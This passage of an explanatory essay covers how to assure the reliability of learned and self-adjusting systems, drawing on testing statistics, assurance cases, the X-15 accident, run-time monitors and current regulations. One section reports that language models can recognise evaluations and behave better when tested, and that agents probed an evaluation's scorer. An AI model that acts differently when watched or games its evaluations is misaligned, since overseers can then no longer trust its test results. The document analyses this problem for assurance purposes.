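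For the alarm model, 100 correct labels give an upper bound of 3% on the failure probability. To support a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, testers need about 30,000 demands without a failure, or about 46,000 for 99% confidence. If the system fails once during testing, the total for 95% confidence rises to about 47,000.

These numbers are achievable for some equipment. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A reactor's shutdown system may face only a few real demands in its life, so testers have to simulate them. At ten minutes each, 30,000 simulated demands take 5,000 hours, or about seven months of continuous running.

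For equipment that runs continuously, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 3/*t* on the hourly failure rate after *t* hours without failure. Supporting a rate of one failure per billion hours therefore takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years for one copy or 342 years for a thousand copies running day and night. Littlewood and Strigini say this is the most commonly quoted requirement for catastrophic failures in civil airliners, and that it still leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

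### Two papers on the limits of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center looked for a way around these numbers and found none. Their example was a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies on test, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

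One shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and use a statistical model to predict how reliable the program will be after the next fix. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from six programs and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

Another shortcut is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But testers can confirm that the failures are independent only by watching for joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would occur if failures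 were independent. Learned models should have the same problem, since two models trained on the same images are likely to miss the same cracks.

Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a lower reliability requirement or give up measuring reliability by experiment, and wrote that "neither option is very appealing."

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion using a different method, Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. If the assessor starts with no view, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. To justify much more confidence than that, the assessor needs strong grounds for it before the test begins.

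A good development process provides weaker grounds for relying on a system than one might hope. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose the pipe factory's monthly retraining has produced twelve good weld-inspection models in a row. The chance that the thirteenth is good is then 13/14, or 93%, which is far too low if a bad model could cause an explosion.

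Software can be extremely reliable, but it is difficult to know this before the system goes into use. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, which engineers know because many copies ran for a long time. Standards have never fully resolved this difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly for its most demanding level, but also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

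### How learning strains the assumptions

The 3/*n* bound holds only if test conditions match those in use, the demands are independent and the system stays the same. Fixed automation can violate any of these assumptions, but learning makes each violation more likely or harder to notice.

Distribution shift can make tests a poor guide to use, but an upper bound on the error rate can mislead even when the tests have the right overall mix of cases. Suppose the alarm model labels 30,000 alarms correctly, and only 30 of them came from plant start-ups. The bound is 1 in 10,000 for alarms in general, but about 1 in 10 for start-up alarms. An engineer can't read the model's rules to check how it handles start-ups, so those 30 cases are most of the evidence.

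Test cases are not independent when they share a cause. If the factory tests its weld inspector on 30,000 X-rays taken from 300 pipes, and images of the same pipe tend to pass or fail together, the test may be worth little more than 300 cases, which gives a bound of 1%. This mistake is easy to make with learned models because testers can easily multiply images by cropping, rotating or simulating them. An assessor who notices the problem can still derive cautious bounds from failure-free tests without assuming independence, as Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*.

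The assumption that holds least well is that the system stays the same. If inspectors recheck 5,000 of a frozen model's labels in a year and find no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.06%. With monthly retraining, each version has only about 417 of those labels, so the bound for the version in use is 0.7%, twelve times higher for the same amount of checking. The furnace controller adjusts itself every hour. If it makes one decision a minute, each setting lasts for only 60 decisions, and an hour without errors gives a bound of about 5%.

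Butler and Finelli point out in a footnote that a system whose failure probability changes over time would need even more testing than one whose failure probability is constant, because testers would have to estimate the probability at every moment of interest. They add that nobody should expect this to be feasible if even the constant case is hopeless. The point applies directly to systems that learn in service, although Butler and Finelli were not thinking of machine learning.

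### When an earlier version's record counts

Starting from zero at every update seems wasteful, since the new version usually resembles the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…*, worked out how far an assessor can safely rely on the old version's record when judging the new one. They assume the replacement does the same job in the same environment, as when a nuclear plant renews its protection system. The assessor then needs some confidence, *c*, that the new version is no worse than the old one.

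Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. Before any tests of the new version, the worst average failure probability consistent with those beliefs is about 11%, because the assessor's beliefs don't rule out that the new version, if it is worse, fails every time. A thousand tests without a failure make that very unlikely and reduce the figure to about 1 in 1,000.

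Even an unlimited number of tests without a failure cannot bring the figure any lower, because the assessor has claimed nothing better than 1 in 1,000 for the old version. Littlewood and colleagues get below this limit by letting the assessor argue that the old version may be much better than that, or even free of faults. That argument can be reasonable for a small shutdown program, but it hardly works for a trained classifier, which normally has a known error rate.

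Littlewood and colleagues also show that one seemingly cautious shortcut is too optimistic. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one might start with the same beliefs about it as about the old one, then update them with the new test results. A really bad version would probably fail during the tests, but the new version might be a bad one that has improved just enough to pass, and the shortcut gives that possibility too little weight. In one of their examples, the old version's failure probability averages about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 tests of the new version without a failure, the shortcut gives about 1 in 112,000, while the cautious calculation gives 1 in 38,000.

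Doubt about the improvement increases the number of tests needed. With *c* at 90% in the same example, 100,000 clean tests support a failure probability of only about 1 in 8,800. The ordinary calculation at 99% confidence, which ignores the old version, requires 40,394 tests to support the same figure. The comparison is rough because one method bounds an average and the other bounds the probability itself, but it suggests that an old record helps little unless the assessor is nearly certain about the change.

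So the value of an old record depends on what justifies *c*. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that confidence might come from a bug fix, from extra safety checks around an unchanged program, or from formal analysis of both versions. In each case, engineers can identify what changed. Retraining may change every parameter, so they have to justify *c* by other means, such as a penalty for new errors during training and a retest on the cases that matter most. They also have to define "no worse". The refinery's retrained model was better on alarms overall but much worse on compressors, so its better overall rate did not justify carrying over the compressor record.

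A similar argument applies when the system stays the same and its surroundings change. Engineers reused the inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, believing the new conditions were no more demanding. They were wrong, and the rocket was lost in 1996.

### Models that recognise a test

Some recent language models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, perhaps because test scenarios look artificial. Testers usually assume that a system cannot do this.

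In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to train versions of OpenAI's models to avoid covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. In simulated tasks designed to elicit such actions, the trained models acted covertly much less often. But their written reasoning often mentioned that the task might be a test, and the researchers found evidence that recognising this itself made the models behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. The size of the effect outside these simulations is uncertain, also because a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what it has detected. In a related problem, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 put their effort into finding out how an evaluation's scorer worked.

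The 3/*n* bound can be far too low if a model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises a share *r* of its tests and never fails those, but fails with probability *q* in the other tests and in real use. Its failure rate in testing is then only (1 − *r*)*q*. If it recognises 95% of tests, 30,000 tests without a failure seem to support a bound of 1 in 10,000 but support only 1 in 500. If it recognises every test, no number of clean tests can put a bound on its failure rate in use.

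The worry that a model will behave differently when tested applies to general-purpose models that can reason about their situation. A small weld-inspection model can't recognize a test. It could still behave differently on test images from another scanner, but testers can fix that by using images from the production line.

### What the DASH-3 exercise supports

The US Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, compared plans made by people with plans generated by AI tools. According to the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best machine-generated plans were 97% "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% for human plans. People took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and the AI tools took less than one. Many readers would take these figures as a strong reason to trust AI planning tools.

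The 97% is hard to interpret because the account does not give the number of plans. If one of 33 plans was invalid, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If nine of 300 were invalid, the upper limit would be about 5%. An Air Force colonel, John Ohlund, also said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning output that a model has made up, but the account does not say how many outputs the team checked.

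Even a large number of plans might not show that a tool is reliable, because plans for the same problem are not independent. In the previous experiment, DASH-2, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems, according to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy*. A single error in how a tool interprets a problem can produce hundreds of bad plans at once. A tool that solved 20 independent problems without a failure could still fail on up to 14% of similar problems.

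The 97% is also the best score among seven teams, six from industry and one from the Air Force. If all seven tools were equally good, with 90% of their plans valid, and judges assessed 33 independent plans from each, the chance that at least one tool would score 97% or better would be about two in three. A fair estimate for the winner would need a second trial on new problems.

The gap between 97% and 48% is too wide to be chance unless the number of plans was very small, but the conditions probably account for part of it. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund explained that the organisers had deliberately given participants problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. The participants also worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. The company behind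 the 97% tool had reformatted the briefing material so that its software could process it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and producing such plans was only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model.

The exercise therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that one well-prepared tool beat these people on these unfamiliar problems. It is good evidence that the tools deserve further trials. It gives little indication of how often their plans would work in a war, because nobody carried the plans out against an enemy. Henley reports that participants' trust rose during the experiment, and quotes a lieutenant who trusted the tools more after finding that some of their plans were "about 80% solutions". The lieutenant seems to have trusted them as a starting point for her own planning, and the evidence supports that use better than using the plans unedited.

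### Assurance cases

When tests alone cannot justify relying on a system, engineers can combine them with other evidence in an assurance case. They start with a claim about a stated use, break it into smaller claims and give evidence for each. For the weld inspector, the main claim might be that the model misses no more than one cracked weld in 1,000 on carbon steel pipe up to 20 mm thick. Testing the model on about 3,000 cracked welds without a miss would support that number. The engineers would also have to show that those welds resemble the ones in production, that the labels are right, and that the factory will notice when conditions change.

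AMLAS, a method from the University of York, guides engineers through building such a case for a machine-learning component. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role and the hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn the safety requirements of the whole system into requirements that a model can meet.
3. Justify the training and test data.
4. Justify the choices made in training.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers did not use.
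6. Show that it still behaves acceptably once it is part of the larger system.

At the pipe factory, someone ought to notice during the data stage that there are lead arrows beside the bad welds. An update would require revisiting at least the data, training and verification stages, so a factory that retrained every month would need to automate much of the work or accept a case supported by very little evidence.

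The main objections apply to assurance cases in general. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and was lost with all 14 people aboard. The official review supports her argument. It found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work. One remedy is to pay a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe, though that team will depend on the developers for much of its information.

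Littlewood and Strigini also object that people usually combine test results, past experience and good practice informally and unconvincingly. They argue that even a rigorous combination would raise an assessor's confidence only a little, because each piece of evidence is weak compared with what the strictest requirements demand. AMLAS makes it easier to see what an argument rests on, but it doesn't quantify how much "sufficiently representative" data should raise confidence. An assessor can at least use the calculations in the 2020 paper to work out how certain the developers' claim requires them to be that an update is no worse than the version it replaces, and then check whether anything in the case justifies that certainty.

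It may be easier to require less reliability from the learned component. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the rest of the system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable, for example by adding separate safety mechanisms. Suppose the factory can tolerate one missed crack in a million. Testing the X-ray model alone to that standard would take three million cracked welds, which the factory could never find. If it also checks every weld with ultrasound, and each method misses one crack in 1,000, then 3,000 cracked welds for each would be enough, provided that cracks missed by one method are no more likely to be missed by the other. Knight and Leveson's programs give reason to doubt that condition, so the factory should try both methods on the same hairline cracks before it multiplies the two miss rates.

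## Limits on learning while a system is in use

A simpler safeguard that doesn't learn can back up a system that keeps changing after it enters service, just as ultrasound can back up the factory's X-ray model. How much change engineers can permit depends on what the safeguard can catch.

### Frozen models and models that keep learning

A frozen model is still the model that was tested, but the test results go out of date as conditions change. At the refinery, compressors wear, suppliers change and the company replaces sensors, so a model that labelled 98% of alarms correctly at installation might label only 94% correctly two years later. This happens faster in war, because the enemy is trying to make the model obsolete. If an army needs three months to retest its drone detector after every update, the enemy may have changed its drones by the time each update is in use.

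In-service learning keeps up with such changes, but the system can also learn the wrong thing. For example, the alarm model might learn from the alarms operators dismiss. If tired operators wrongly dismiss 5% of genuine compressor alarms, the model starts to label similar alarms "spurious". Operators then dismiss more of them, and the model learns from those dismissals too. Its agreement with the operators rises, which looks like better accuracy, but the refinery misses more real faults. An enemy could also use data poisoning against a system that learns in the field.

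Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give reasons to worry both about leaving a deployed system unchanged and about continuing to tune it. They list loss of performance after deployment among the risks of AI weapons. But they also warn that repeated tuning for one setting can make a weapon worse in others, including settings that its training data covered but where nobody has tested it. For example, if an army tunes a system for a year in one country, the system may become less useful in the next.

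One compromise is to test each new setting automatically before it takes effect. If 1% of new settings are dangerous and the test catches 99% of those, a system that changes monthly would install a dangerous setting about once in 830 years, and one that changes hourly about once in 14 months. Both would spend the same expected time under dangerous settings, about 53 minutes a year, because an hourly setting lasts only an hour. The pace of change therefore hardly matters if a bad setting does its damage slowly, but hourly changes are far more dangerous if a bad setting can wreck a furnace in ten minutes.

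Another compromise is to let a copy of the model learn from live data without controlling anything. Engineers can compare the copy's outputs with those of the frozen model controlling the system, test the copy, and install it when it is clearly better. The system adapts more slowly this way, but a tested model stays in control, which seems the better choice for most plants. The case for letting the controlling model itself learn in service is stronger when conditions change faster than anyone can test a replacement, as they do for an aircraft that leaves the atmosphere and returns within minutes.

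### The X-15's self-adjusting flight controls

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. Its tail surfaces worked well in thick air but hardly at all in thin air, so a correction that was right at one altitude was far too weak or too strong at another. In simplified form, the turning effect of a correction is proportional to *K* × *P*, where *K*, the gain, is how far the surfaces move for a given error, and *P* is the pressure of the oncoming air. If *P* falls to a hundredth of its value, *K* has to rise a hundredfold to keep the same effect. *K* has to fall again just as quickly on the way down.

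Two of the three X-15s had gains that the pilot selected. The third, the X-15-3, had the MH-96, a controller that adjusted the gains itself. The MH-96 did not learn from training data and changed only a few numbers by a fixed rule, so it resembles in-service learning only in a limited way. The controller made the aircraft easier to handle on re-entry. It also compensated for failed electronic components so well that pilots usually didn't notice the failures.

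On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 went out of control at 230,000 feet and close to five times the speed of sound, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. The crash killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the wingtip began to arc and disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for his computer and instruments. Ground controllers kept telling him he was in good shape while the aircraft's nose drifted to the right.

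At 10:33:05, Adams switched to direct control of the small thrusters that steer the aircraft in thin air. He was supposed to disengage the MH-96 then, but the evidence indicates that he forgot. A minute later the aircraft was spinning. It came out of the spin at 10:34:30, upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel, as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

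Writers differ on how much to blame the controller. A caption from Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that attributes the crash to "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". Barshi and colleagues write that the untested experiment started the trouble, the controller and the display made it worse, and the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions became clear. The accounts are compatible, because the MH-96 controller did not start the spin but its oscillations produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft.

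Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate when its gain was near the maximum. The X-15-3 had made 64 earlier flights without being lost, but a record that short cannot rule out a loss rate of nearly one in 20 flights. The safeguard against the controller was the pilot, who had to remember to turn it off despite an extremely high workload and a display that probably misled him. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* describes an adaptive controller that accounts for the limits on how far the control surfaces can move, which would make the adaptation itself safer. Engineers can also leave the adaptive part unchanged and put an automatic limit around it.

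### How a run-time monitor works

A run-time monitor is a separate, simpler component that checks a system's actions and overrides any outside set limits. Auto-GCAS, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, does this for a pilot's actions rather than a learned controller's. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) says that, until engineers can prove how neural networks will behave, run-time monitoring is the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers.

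With a learned controller flying a jet towards the edge of its permitted airspace, the process has five steps:

1. The controller reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude and outputs a command, such as a rate of roll.
2. The monitor calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a simple backup manoeuvre, such as a level turn, began now.
3. If that path stays within every limit with room to spare, the controller's command goes through unchanged.
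4. If there is little room left, the monitor replaces some or all of the command with the backup's.
5. Once the aircraft is clear of the limit, the controller gets full control back.

The second step matters because an aircraft can be inside its limits but unable to avoid crossing them. A level turn at speed *V* and bank angle *β* has a radius of *V*²/(*g* tan *β*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2,350 metres, so a jet flying straight at the boundary from 500 metres away can't stay inside by making this turn. The monitor has to act at least 2,350 metres from the boundary, and earlier to allow time to roll into the turn. At twice the speed and the same bank angle, the radius is four times as long.

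Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, express this as a test that a computer can run continuously. Let *h*(*x*) be the room left when the aircraft is in state *x*, so that *h* is negative once it breaks a limit. If there are several limits, *h* is the smallest of the margins. The state *x* is safe if two conditions hold:

- *h* stays at or above zero along the whole backup path from *x*, for a set time *T*
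- by the end of *T*, the aircraft has reached a condition in which the backup can keep it safe indefinitely

Older monitors switch abruptly to the backup. The system that Singletary and colleagues built, called Guardrails, blends the two commands gradually. In its simplest form, the blend is

command = (1 − λ) × controller's command + λ × backup's command

where λ is 0 when there is plenty of room and rises towards 1 near a limit.

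The safety test does not use the learned controller's parameters, *w*, so engineers can verify the limits, the backup and the model of the aircraft once, and that evidence stays valid however often they retrain the controller. The monitor would work even if *w* changed every second, which makes it the most promising way to permit in-service learning.

In September 2024, the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew Guardrails on the X-62A, a modified F-16. Guardrails passed all 14 tests over five flights. In some tests, the pilot tried to break the limits. In one, a pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between the two limits, and λ never quite reached 1, so he always kept some control. In another, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll through a boundary while λ stayed close to 1.

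Fourteen passes alone could not rule out a failure rate of about one in five, so confidence in Guardrails depends mainly on its mathematical proof. The proof holds for a model of the aircraft, and the real aircraft can behave differently. In one test, the engineers capped the commanded load at 4 *g*, which in their model guarantees that the actual load stays below 4 *g*. In flight, the measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a *g*. This did no harm, but it is a good reason to set limits somewhat below the point of real danger.

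All these flights had a human at the controls. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related monitor over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A, where the aircraft had to avoid another one in its path. A pilot who is trying to break the rules is a severe test, but a learned controller might send faster or stranger sequences of commands than any pilot would.

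### Errors that a monitor lets through

A monitor can enforce only limits that engineers know how to write down and measure. For an armed drone, these might include a permitted area, a time window and a ban on firing towards friendly troops. If the drone's classifier mistakes an ambulance inside that area for a missile launcher, the attack breaks none of those limits and the monitor allows it. Recognising the ambulance would take another classifier, which would need as much evidence that it was reliable as the first. Monitors are therefore much better at protecting an aircraft from its controller's errors than at preventing attacks on the wrong people.

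The monitor may also receive bad data. During Adams's flight, the instruments were unreliable, and a monitor that relied on them would have calculated the wrong path. The monitor needs its own sensors, or at least a way to detect when the shared ones disagree.

Some tasks have no safe backup. A jet can level off and a chemical plant can return to ordinary control, but a missile defence battery under attack has no equivalent. Holding fire may let a missile through, and firing may kill a friendly pilot. A monitor can then do little more than hand the decision to a person, who may have only seconds to make it.

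Performance can also decline within the limits, as when a controller gradually uses more steam or makes slightly worse rubber without ever triggering an override. If the monitor corrects a worsening controller without telling operators, they may see a smooth record and trust the controller too much, much as the MH-96's compensation kept X-15 pilots from noticing failed components. A simple remedy is to count the monitor's interventions. If they rise from two a month to thirty after an update, the controller has probably got worse, even if no incident has occurred.

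### The distillation column at ENEOS Materials

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, has used a learned controller for several years within limits of this kind. The plant, owned by JSR until 2022 and now by ENEOS Materials, makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. One distillation column was hard to control because the weather affected it and the company wanted to use as much waste heat as possible while keeping the liquid level steady. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes.

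Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, trained a reinforcement-learning model on a simulator of the plant. Engineers first used past operating data to check whether the model was stable and what it did when problems occurred. For six months the model then only recommended valve settings, and operators typed in those they accepted. If engineers could not explain the model's behaviour, they returned it to training. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the model then controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators did not have to take over, and every product met its specification.

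The plant already had most of the safeguards. Rule-based limits restricted what the model could do, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the model and return to conventional control. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that the AI model "was never the only safety barrier". The setup is close to the textbook arrangement of controller, monitor and backup, although the backup here means more work for the operators.

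Control room operators did not trust the model at first. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls operators phoning during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the model. They were nervous because it operated the valves in ways they had not thought of. They later became comfortable with it, and one colleague now puts its reliability at "100%", a figure no operating record could support. Thirty-five days without a failure is consistent with failures as often as every 12 days or so. Four years without one would support a rate of no more than about one failure in 16 months, and only if the model had stayed the same throughout.

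The control model apparently did not stay the same. According to Yokogawa's account, a new version with "even higher stability" took over in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa (2023) lists as a benefit that "the same AI control model could remain in use" after modifications during a routine shutdown. Perhaps the old model would still have worked and the company improved it anyway, or perhaps the two statements refer to different shutdowns. If the model was replaced, the years of safe operation are not all evidence for one model.

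Either way, this looks like periodic updating. The model learned on a simulator, and engineers used plant data to refine it. When they build a new version, they keep the old one to fall back on. The plant's success is therefore good evidence for learned control, but it provides almost no evidence for learning in service. Yokogawa calls the model "self-learning", which could lead readers to think it learns while it runs the column.

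Control Global reports that the model has run for more than four years without problems of its own, through temperature changes of about 40°C, and that it cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. These figures come from the vendor and its customer, who both benefit from them. The design of the trial deserves more weight than the figures because other plants can copy it. The team chose a task that conventional controllers did badly, gave operators months to watch the model, and kept every older safeguard.

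### The X-62A and its safety pilots

The US military's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) changed its software much faster. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran it with the Air Force to test whether machine-learning agents could fly a fighter in close combat. The agents flew the X-62A, which later carried Guardrails. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the agents were reprogrammed almost daily. The Air Force Research Laboratory adds that engineers could switch the aircraft's algorithms in minutes, so pilots sometimes tested agents from two programmes within hours of each other.

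No agent stayed the same long enough to build a useful record. The team could fly them because the aircraft's protection did not depend on the agents. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Engineers left the system unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft for AI. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said that every test had been "low risk", no more dangerous than an ordinary F-16 flight.

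Gray's trust seems well calibrated. He trusts the safety trips, which are fixed automation with a record of more than two decades, and he does not have to judge an agent that somebody rewrote the night before. He still found the trips disconcerting, because the situation seems to keep getting worse for a moment before it improves.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in just over a second, which leaves a safety pilot little time to notice and correct a mistake. Pilots did not have to use their safety switch in the dogfights, and the Air Force reported no violations of its training rules. The number of automatic trips over all 21 flights would be better evidence about the agents, but neither DefenseScoop nor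 The War Zone reports it.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) is a hazard analysis for a planned flight test in which a monitored neural network would fly as wingman to another aircraft. In addition to the monitor, the plan keeps a safety pilot on board as "the last line of safety" and adds extra distance between the aircraft so that a pilot has time to recover if the network breaks a limit. It also requires a simulation of every scenario before the flight.

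ACE also tried to measure trust while pilots were flying. DARPA (2023) describes L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded pilots' physiological responses. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which nine pilots monitored an agent in live mock dogfights while also managing a mission. The researchers recorded how often pilots disengaged the agent or looked across to check it, and how hard they were working. Pilots who trust the agent probably check it less often.

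Such measures suit changing systems better than a questionnaire after landing because they can show trust changing within one flight, but they do not show whether that trust is justified. Highland and colleagues say that researchers still have to sort their measurements into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. Smith and Schnell, in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, report that a system for directing pilots' attention raised their trust and performance and lowered their workload. The better performance is encouraging, but higher trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agents too little. To find out, researchers would have to vary the agent's performance and see whether pilots check it more when it gets worse. This test would be especially useful after a software change.

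Tests have since moved closer to military use. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that agents using an infrared sensor carried out 27 intercepts in eight flights. In July 2026, the Air Force began testing autonomy on more F-16s (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*). *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (EIN Presswire) reports that the Test Pilot School also tested rules that keep autonomous aircraft within operating limits set by their users. Such limits are useful when the permitted area changes daily, but somebody then has to check each day's limits, whereas engineers had years to verify the safety trips.

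### What the rules allow in late 2026

Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, said in the 2024 ACE video that there was no civil or military route to certify machine learning for flight-critical systems. Rules on learned systems have developed since, but few directly permit or prohibit learning in service. Most regulate it through their requirements for changes to a system.

| Rule or guidance | Learning in service | What a change triggers |
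|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation (applies from January 2027) | Allowed within safety limits that the manufacturer sets | A new assessment if the change was unplanned and adds risk that needs new protection |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Allowed | A new assessment after a substantial change, unless the provider specified it in advance |
| US change plans for medical devices | Possible if the approved plan covers it | No new application if the change follows the plan |
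| EASA guidance of 2024 and the SAE/EUROCAE draft standard | Outside their scope | Review as a change to an approved design |
| IEC 61508 (2010 edition) | Related techniques "not recommended" above the lowest safety level | An analysis of the change's impact, then a repeat of the affected safety work |
| UK, US and Canadian nuclear regulators' paper (2024) | No specific permission or ban | Each country's existing procedure for plant modifications |
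| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | No outright ban | New testing if learning changes how the weapon operates |
| UK JSP 936 (2024) | No outright ban | Renewed evaluation as part of continuing assurance |

The Machinery Regulation deals with "self-evolving behaviour" most directly. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have such behaviour, and the machine must not alter its own settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. The furnace controller could keep adjusting its heating but not the setting of its emergency cut-off. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so a manufacturer could argue that the term does not cover a frozen model.

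The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems had not begun to apply by October 2026. When they do, a provider whose system keeps learning will not need a new assessment for each change it described in the original one. The provider will also have to reduce the risk of feedback loops like the one between the alarm model and the tired operators. These duties will not cover the ACE agents or their European equivalents, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

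American medical regulation has the most developed version of this idea. A manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what risks they bring. Once the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A similar plan for the weld inspector might permit monthly retraining on new X-rays of carbon steel, but not a move to stainless steel. It might also require each new version to detect every weld in a fixed set of cracked welds, and require a return to the old version if the error rate on the line exceeds a stated figure.

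Nobody can predict the values that a learning system's billions of parameters will take, but engineers can specify in advance which inputs it may learn from, how well it must perform and what it must never do. A run-time monitor enforces much the same limits. This approach works when engineers can measure failure quickly, as they can by checking a furnace's temperature. It works badly for a system that identifies targets, because engineers may discover that it has learned something wrong only after a strike on the wrong building.

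Aviation regulators have so far avoided the question of learning in use. Guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, assumes that training finishes before approval and that the model is then frozen. SAE and EUROCAE, two industry bodies, have been drafting a standard that makes the same assumption. For run-time monitors, ASTM F3269-21, a standard from another industry body, already recommends how to certify an aircraft that uses one.

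The general safety standard IEC 61508 predates modern machine learning. For its three higher safety levels, it recommends against using AI to correct faults and against software that reconfigures itself while running. Engineers may still use either technique, but they have to justify it. A supplementary report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), discusses how to use AI in safety functions, including behind a conventional monitor, but sets no requirements. The nuclear regulators' paper likewise offers principles and leaves each country's licensing rules in place. At a nuclear plant, every retraining that could affect safety would therefore be a plant modification, which makes frequent updates expensive and in-service learning close to impossible.

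Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that no binding standards govern how countries design, test or deploy military AI. That is roughly true internationally, but Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon. If machine learning changes how an autonomous weapon operates, the directive requires the weapon to be tested again to confirm that it is still safe and works as intended. Taken literally, this means that a weapon that learned during a mission would need new tests before it could act on what it had learned, so the directive seems to permit only periodic updates. JSP 936 requires continuing evaluation but has no comparable trigger for retesting, so it leaves more to judgement. Both are internal orders that the departments bound by them can rewrite.

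## What operators need to know and practise

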